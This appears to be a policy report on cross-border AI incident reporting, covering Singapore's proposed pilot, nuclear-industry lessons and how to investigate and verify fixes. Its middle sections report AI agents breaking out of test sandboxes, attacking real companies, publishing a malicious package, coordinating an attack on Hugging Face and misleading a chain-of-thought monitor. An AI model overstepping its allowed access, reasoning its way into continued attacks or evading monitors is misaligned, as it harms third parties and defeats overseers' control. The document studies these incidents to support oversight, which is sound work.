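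The WHO regulations and the nuclear convention rely on governments to report bad news about themselves, which they are more likely to do if they expect others to find out anyway. The Soviet Union couldn't hide fallout that its neighbours could measure. But governments don't always admit to incidents that others detect. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility, and no government has accepted it.

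The WHO can also act on unofficial information, such as accounts of an outbreak from doctors or journalists. It can ask the country to verify the report and expects an initial answer within 24 hours, which gives countries less reason to stay silent.

Prompt reporting can hurt the country that reports. South African scientists identified the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and the country quickly told the WHO. Within days, many governments had banned flights from southern Africa, and any government watching would have noticed that South Africa's openness led to travel bans. The WHO's regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions but can't prevent them.

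Governments have more reasons to keep quiet about AI incidents. The developer may be one of the country's most valuable companies, or the incident may reveal a secret capability or an unfixed software flaw. Outsiders also have no equivalent of a radiation detector for AI incidents. A company can notice a break-in without knowing that an AI agent did it or whose agent it was. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting partly because developers usually see the danger first and have the least incentive to report it.

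The country where the damage occurs generally has more reason to report an incident than the country where the developer is based, but it has less information. An arrangement that accepted reports from both would be harder for either government to block. Governments would also report more readily if they got something in return, such as the agent's logs or help with repairs, and if other members agreed not to impose a sudden ban unless the danger required one.

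### The October meeting and Singapore's proposal

On 28 October 2026, Norway and Finland hosted an online leaders' meeting on frontier AI safety. The European Commission and 22 countries took part, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The meeting followed the September call for control of frontier models, which neither the United States nor China had signed. About 30 countries had endorsed the call by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), but most companies that train frontier models are still based in the United States and China, neither of which has endorsed it.

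At the meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing incident reports. Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then explore ways to collect and exchange it securely. They would use the pilot to find practical problems before deciding whether to build anything larger.

The pilot would accept reports from governments, businesses and other users of AI, including near misses that no law requires anyone to report. Wong noted that information about the safety of these models comes from the companies that build them, although users also encounter serious failures. Accepting reports from users makes sense for a country like Singapore, which has many users of frontier models but no authority over most of their developers. However, users can describe what an agent did but can rarely explain why, which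 limits what others can learn from their reports.

Wong wanted small groups of countries from different regions to develop the tools, and each country to decide for itself whether to take part and whether to adopt them. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that exchanges would respect security and commercial sensitivities. Norway and Finland said in a joint statement that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

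The main development since then is the Paris Declaration, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Singapore, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to the text published by the Dutch government, the signatories see value in aligning how they classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious cyber and control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". This covers more than most laws do because it includes warning signs. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new international mechanism would help and what it might cover.

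Norway is likely to keep the subject on the agenda. It has made frontier AI safety its priority for chairing Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 12 November, Norway and Britain also signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Cabinet Office, 2026), promising to exchange knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. But the statement doesn't mention incident reporting and creates no legal obligations.

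### What the UN, the OECD and the EU could add

The UN has the widest membership. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Recurring themes included unequal access to AI, technical capacity, human rights and the protection of children. A forum this large could help get warnings to countries without AI companies, but its members would struggle to agree quickly on a detailed procedure.

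Smaller groups are closer to the practical work. Incident sharing was among the main AI topics at this year's G7 summit, where France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The OECD already has a common reporting form. Digital Watch reports that OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann also pointed to an emerging incident framework from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. The pilot could use the categories in the OECD's form instead of creating new ones.

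The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to an international recipient of incident reports, because it receives serious-incident reports about the most capable general-purpose models on behalf of 27 countries. The AI Act doesn't create a similar route for reports to reach governments outside the EU.

Many countries would have trouble handling a warning. A November 2026 assessment of national readiness found that fewer than 30 percent of the countries it covered had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. If the 22 countries at the October meeting were typical, at most six would have such arrangements. They are probably better prepared than average, since they chose to attend, but a pilot would still have to help some members set up an office to receive reports.

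### How one report would travel

Suppose a port operator in Singapore uses a scheduling agent that runs on an American model. Without being told to, the agent finds a leaked password and tries to log in to a Dutch shipping company's system. A filter blocks the attempt. Nobody is hurt, so this is a near miss. Under a pilot like the one Wong proposed, the report might be passed on as follows.

| Step | What would happen | Position in December 2026 |
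|---|---|---|
| Record | The operator saves the agent's logs and notes the model's version | Possible now, if someone notices the attempt |
| Report | The operator sends a form with common categories to a contact point in Singapore | The OECD's form exists, but the pilot has no agreed categories or contact points |
| Ask the developer | Singapore asks the American company for its logs and whether other customers have had the problem | Possible informally, but the pilot has no agreed procedure |
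| Sort | Officials decide whether to escalate, alert or discard | Research proposals exist, but no agreed international procedure |
| Send | Singapore warns the Netherlands and other members through a secure channel | Cybersecurity teams have channels that might carry it, but the pilot has none |
| Check | Members look for similar attempts and add them to the same record | No shared incident number and no duty to reply |
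| Correct | Singapore updates or withdraws the warning once the cause is clear | No agreed procedure |

Under the eight criteria, this case would be an alert, or an immediate escalation if officials decided that the developer had lost control of its model. The operator is the agent's user and the developer may know nothing about the attempt, so two careful officials could easily disagree about which applies. Members would have to settle such cases in advance, perhaps by working through twenty invented reports together and comparing their decisions before they exchange real reports.

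The request to the developer is likely to be the weakest step. Singapore can't use a voluntary pilot to force an American company to search its other customers' records, and the United States hasn't joined the September call. The developer might still cooperate, especially if it is Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI, which all committed to information sharing in the Paris Declaration. If it refused, Singapore could still tell the Netherlands about the attempt and the leaked password, which would be enough for the shipping company to change the password and search its own logs.

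## Turning reports into fewer repeated failures

A warning prevents failures only if someone who receives it changes a design, an instruction or a test. The American nuclear industry received a clear warning in 1977 but failed to act on it before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. After the accident, the industry built a system for learning from incidents that AI developers could partly copy.

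### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. Because of a misleading instrument reading, the operators thought there was plenty of water and turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing what had escaped. After about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and blocked the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and no fuel melted.

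On 28 March 1979, almost the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the same kind of instrument misled the operators, and they cut back the emergency cooling. This time the reactor was near full power and the leak lasted more than two hours. About half the core melted.

Several people had seen the danger coming. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island traced where their warnings stopped:

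- An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in early 1978 that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to tell its customers to keep the emergency pumps running. Another department worried that this could overfill the system. The two never settled the question, and no instruction went out.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, worked out separately how the instrument could mislead operators. His analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox and the regulator, but not the other plants.
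- An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out in January 1978 that operators could easily make this mistake. The NRC didn't notify the plants either.

After the accident, newspapers reported that Babcock & Wilcox's internal analyses contained information that plant operators could have used, and the NRC had to look into those reports, according to Denton's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*. A stricter duty to report would probably not have helped, because the regulator already knew about the 1977 event. Nobody was responsible for working out what the event meant for other plants and making sure they heard.

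### How the nuclear industry screens reports and checks fixes

The Commission called for systematic analysis of operating experience at every plant and an international network to spread the results quickly. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and it soon took over a network for sharing experience. Plants send in reports, and INPO's staff screen all of them, analyse the significant ones and write recommendations. The NRC said in a letter that one organisation should do the screening because American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, too many for any single company to read.

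Since 1989, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has done similar work internationally. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* explains that some WANO documents are advisory, while others contain recommendations that members are expected to carry out. Reviewers from other plants then visit each plant and judge how well it has carried out the recommendations. In 2018, the Utilities Service Alliance, a group of American plant owners, inspected eight plants to make sure they had fully implemented one set of recommendations before the official reviewers arrived. Owners take the reviewers' grades seriously, partly because the grades affect insurance premiums.

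AI has no equivalent of these visits. A developer can ignore a detailed warning from a competitor, and no outside body routinely checks whether it has acted.

The nuclear industry's system for learning from incidents has also failed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. The NRC had warned plants about this kind of corrosion in 1988. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reviewed American plants' performance in 2010 and found that problems people had recognised but misdiagnosed or left unresolved often caused significant events or made them worse. It recommended that whenever an inspector finds a fault, somebody should also ask why the owner hadn't already fixed it.

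### What other AI developers found after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach is the clearest case so far of one AI company's report helping another find its own failures. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its test records for similar cases, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and found three incidents the next day. In August, staff found a fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. In all four, Claude was supposed to break into a simulated target, and its instructions wrongly said that it had no internet access.

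| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Found a password in a file, took administrator control of an outside system and read one person's details | It ran out of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of data | It recognised that the company was real and carried on |
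| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | It kept treating the internet as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

When Anthropic announced the first three incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, all of these break-ins might have stayed unknown.

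The January case seems to resemble Davis-Besse on a smaller scale. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model got out by the same route as the internal research model. If somebody had read the January transcript at the time, the company could have closed that route before the later run.

OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar break-ins, all during tests from the same supplier, Irregular. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular considers them a single issue and told the developers in late July. The four companies then informed the public separately over seven weeks, with Google last. Anthropic found its cases by searching, while the others may have learned of theirs from Irregular. Constantin argues that the problem is mainly one of supplier management, since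 one badly configured test environment is less alarming than four companies independently losing control of their models. That is partly right, but Anthropic's later analysis suggests that the models were also at fault.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs too. Its agents had hijacked accounts on Hugging Face and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). METR gave a general public warning that same month, two months before the breach, when it published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from sandboxes.

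The number of known cases has grown quickly since. Mills (2026) reports in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of incidents. Most have caused no known harm, and some come from tests that the companies designed to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September while it added safeguards.

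### A failure that publicity hasn't stopped

In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The case made headlines around the world. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of rulings on similar AI fabrications. It had about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 by November.

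This count, like other public counts, doesn't measure how often an average user makes the mistake, but it shows that the problem continued despite two years of embarrassing publicity. The usual remedy is to remind lawyers to check their citations, which works only if every lawyer remembers every time. A court filing system that looked up each citation automatically would catch most of the invented cases.

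Developers face the same choice with agents. They can rely on a reminder, such as telling the model that it has no internet access, or they can disconnect the machine, which blocks access even if the model disregards the reminder.

### From logs to a verified fix

After an incident, somebody has to preserve the evidence, reconstruct what happened, find the causes, assign fixes, check that they work and warn others. All the later steps are limited by what evidence was preserved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of evidence that investigators need: logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs should include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, which public databases rarely contain. METR warns that AI systems may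 start to cover up their misbehaviour, so developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems and, at a minimum, prevent agents from editing their own logs.

Ezell and colleagues divide causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, for example its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request or a tool with too many permissions. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent makes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. One incident usually has causes in all three groups, and different people can fix different causes. Sidhu and colleagues also want records of approvals, oversight and design decisions, because the organisation may have contributed to the incident. The table applies these ideas to the malicious package that Claude Mythos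 5 published.

| Where the cause lay | What went wrong | Evidence needed | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing | Training data, and access to the model for experiments | Different training |
| Context | The machine had internet access, and the instructions didn't limit where to look | Prompt and network settings | Isolate the machine and state which targets are allowed |
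| Cognition | The model took the date, 2026, as proof that its surroundings were staged | Chain of thought | Test how models handle mixed signals |
| Organisation | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and nobody was watching the logs live | Messages, contracts and staff interviews | Requirements for suppliers, and live monitoring |

Anthropic changed its mind about the main cause. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It then re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found that fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when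 shown the same computer output without the earlier context. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The diagnosis matters because it determines the fix. If Anthropic had kept to its July account, it could have disconnected the test machines, considered the problem solved and left the reckless behaviour in the model. Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause in the model's training.

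Checking the fix has also proved difficult. In Anthropic's simulation of the scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rate is weak evidence of how the newer models would behave on the real internet, because they caused harm only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

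Tests of the monitoring also gave mixed results. New monitors that can block an agent while it works reliably caught the behaviour. Another new monitor, which reads the chain of thought afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

For the last step, warning others, Anthropic published the transcript for other researchers to study. Developers have no common practice for this step yet. OpenAI said in September that AI developers lack a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident, and that it was working on one.

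### GovAI's recommendations and the objections to them

In September 2026, GovAI, a research organisation, recommended seven changes to the reporting rules in the EU and American states:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something. Hugging Face spent days not knowing who had attacked it.
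5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they have made the changes, and share the lessons across the industry.

The seventh is closest to what the nuclear industry does. GovAI points out that the EU currently requires neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

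The most obvious objection is the time required. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so nobody could fully investigate tens of thousands of episodes. GovAI proposes independent investigations only for sufficiently serious cases, and a central office like INPO could screen short reports of the rest.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Investigators may need to see training data and unreleased models, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. Companies have a legitimate interest in withholding technical details, but if they can also veto the conclusions, readers have little reason to trust an investigation that clears them. A contract could let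 the company remove specific secrets while the investigator states publicly whether the removals affected the findings. METR did something like this in its work on the Hugging Face breach.

That investigation also shows how a company's terms can limit what outsiders learn. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They established that about 1,200 agents had worked together through a message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. But according to METR (2026), their scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the earlier incidents in training and its planned remedies. Those subjects matter most for prevention because they concern why the warnings failed and whether the fixes will work. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the investigation's limits more frightening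 than its findings.

METR says a better investigation would need permission to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic has since given METR wide-ranging access for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and allowed its employees to share confidential information. This is a clear improvement, though METR still depends on the company's consent.

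American air accident investigations offer one way to avoid that dependence. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the aviation regulator, has the legal power to demand evidence. Manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts because they know the equipment best, but take no part in deciding the probable cause.

### Changing tests and thresholds after an incident

An incident can show that a test is missing. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. It has now added one to its pre-release testing. Other developers and government institutes could adopt the same test, preferably with variations, because a model could otherwise learn to behave well only in one familiar scenario. Kumar and colleagues suggest using their registry of agent incidents as a source of realistic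 test scenarios and to check what existing tests leave out.

An incident can also change an estimated probability. Suppose an assessor had estimated that an agent would break into an outside system once in 100,000 test runs, and gave that estimate the same weight as data showing one break-in in 100,000 runs. Anthropic's July search of 141,006 runs found six in which this happened. Combining the two gives 7 events in 241,006 runs, or about one in 34,000, nearly three times the earlier estimate. However, in four of the six runs, the agent attacked the same company. If the assessor counts those four as one incident, making three incidents in total, the combined estimate is about one in 60,000. That choice alone would change the result of the expected-harm calculation by a factor of 1.75.

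Sometimes the right response to an incident is to lower a threshold. Several company thresholds concern attacks on well-defended targets, but in the three incidents that Anthropic described in July, Claude got in with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. A rule that required strict isolation only for models able to defeat strong defences would therefore have taken effect too late. Anthropic now makes suppliers meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A regulator could do the same for any model that can complete simple attacks by itself.

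Not every incident calls for a lower threshold, though. If a model was already above the threshold and its isolation failed, a lower threshold would only apply the same faulty isolation to more models.

### What an absence of reports can prove

Pooling reports across countries also helps people interpret an absence of reported failures. Suppose a country has 1,000 deployments of an agent and none has had a particular failure this year. If each deployment has a probability p of failing in this way, the chance that all 1,000 avoid it is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. If p were higher, the chance of at least one failure would have been above 95 percent, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. For n deployments with no failures, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n.

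| Deployments with no reported failure | Share of failures that people report | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in one country | All | 0.3% |
| 5,000 in five countries | All | 0.06% |
| 5,000 in five countries | One in five | 0.3% |
| 5,000 in five countries | One in twenty | 1.2% |

If people report only one failure in five, the probability that a deployment produces a report is p ÷ 5, where p is the probability that it fails. The data show that p ÷ 5 is at most 0.06 percent, so p could be as high as 0.3 percent. Data from five countries with this reporting rate therefore give no tighter a bound on p than data from one country with complete reporting. If nobody knows what share of failures people report, the data give no useful bound.

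The calculation also assumes that the deployments are alike, with the same model, permissions and safeguards over the same period. This is usually the weakest assumption. If the true rate were zero in four of the countries and 0.3 percent in the fifth, the average would be 0.06 percent, which is within the pooled bound. The fifth country's rate would be five times the pooled figure, so it can rely on that figure only if its deployments resemble the others.

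In Anthropic's search, for example, the overall rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but all six took place in environments from a single supplier. The rate in those environments was presumably higher, and we can infer little from the overall rate about a supplier that isolates its machines properly.

The deployments must also fail independently. A thousand runs in one test environment use the same network settings, so they count as only one test of whether those settings are safe. Countries that pool their reports should also share the number of deployments, the model versions and the main settings. Otherwise they can't tell which deployments to group together.

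### Whether reporting reduces accidents

Nobody has yet shown that incident reporting makes AI accidents less common, and the evidence from older fields is weaker than the popularity of reporting systems suggests. Emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants became much rarer in the two decades after Three Mile Island. But the industry also retrained its operators, redesigned control rooms and faced stricter regulation in that period, so it is hard to tell how much sharing experience contributed.

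Incident reporting has been studied more in medicine. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed 43 studies in 2015 and found some evidence that hospital reporting systems led to changes in procedures, but little evidence that they made patients safer. Studies of data breaches in American states are more encouraging, since identity theft complaints fell where companies had to report breaches. But having to disclose breaches also gives companies a reason to prevent them, so the fall may have had little to do with learning from reports.

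The number of reports can easily rise while the number of incidents falls. Suppose incidents fall from 100 to 60 a year, while a new reporting system raises the share that people report from 10 to 40 percent. Reports rise from 10 to 24, and the system appears to have made things worse. Severe accidents are harder to hide, but they are rare, so their yearly count varies a lot by chance. A country with an unchanged average of four a year will still have two or fewer in about 24 percent of years. A single good year is therefore weak evidence that a new system has halved the rate.

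It would be easier to measure whether specific failures recur. After a warning about a faulty test environment, for example, an authority could ask how many developers checked their own environments within a month and how many later had the same problem. AI also has an advantage over aviation because a developer can run a new model through a copy of an old incident hundreds of times, as Anthropic did. The results are only as reliable as the copy, but developers get them before anyone is hurt.

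Singapore's proposed pilot could provide better evidence if countries joined at different times. Researchers could then compare how often known failures recurred in member and non-member countries. They would probably underestimate the benefit, because a developer that fixes a model after a report from one country usually fixes it for everyone.
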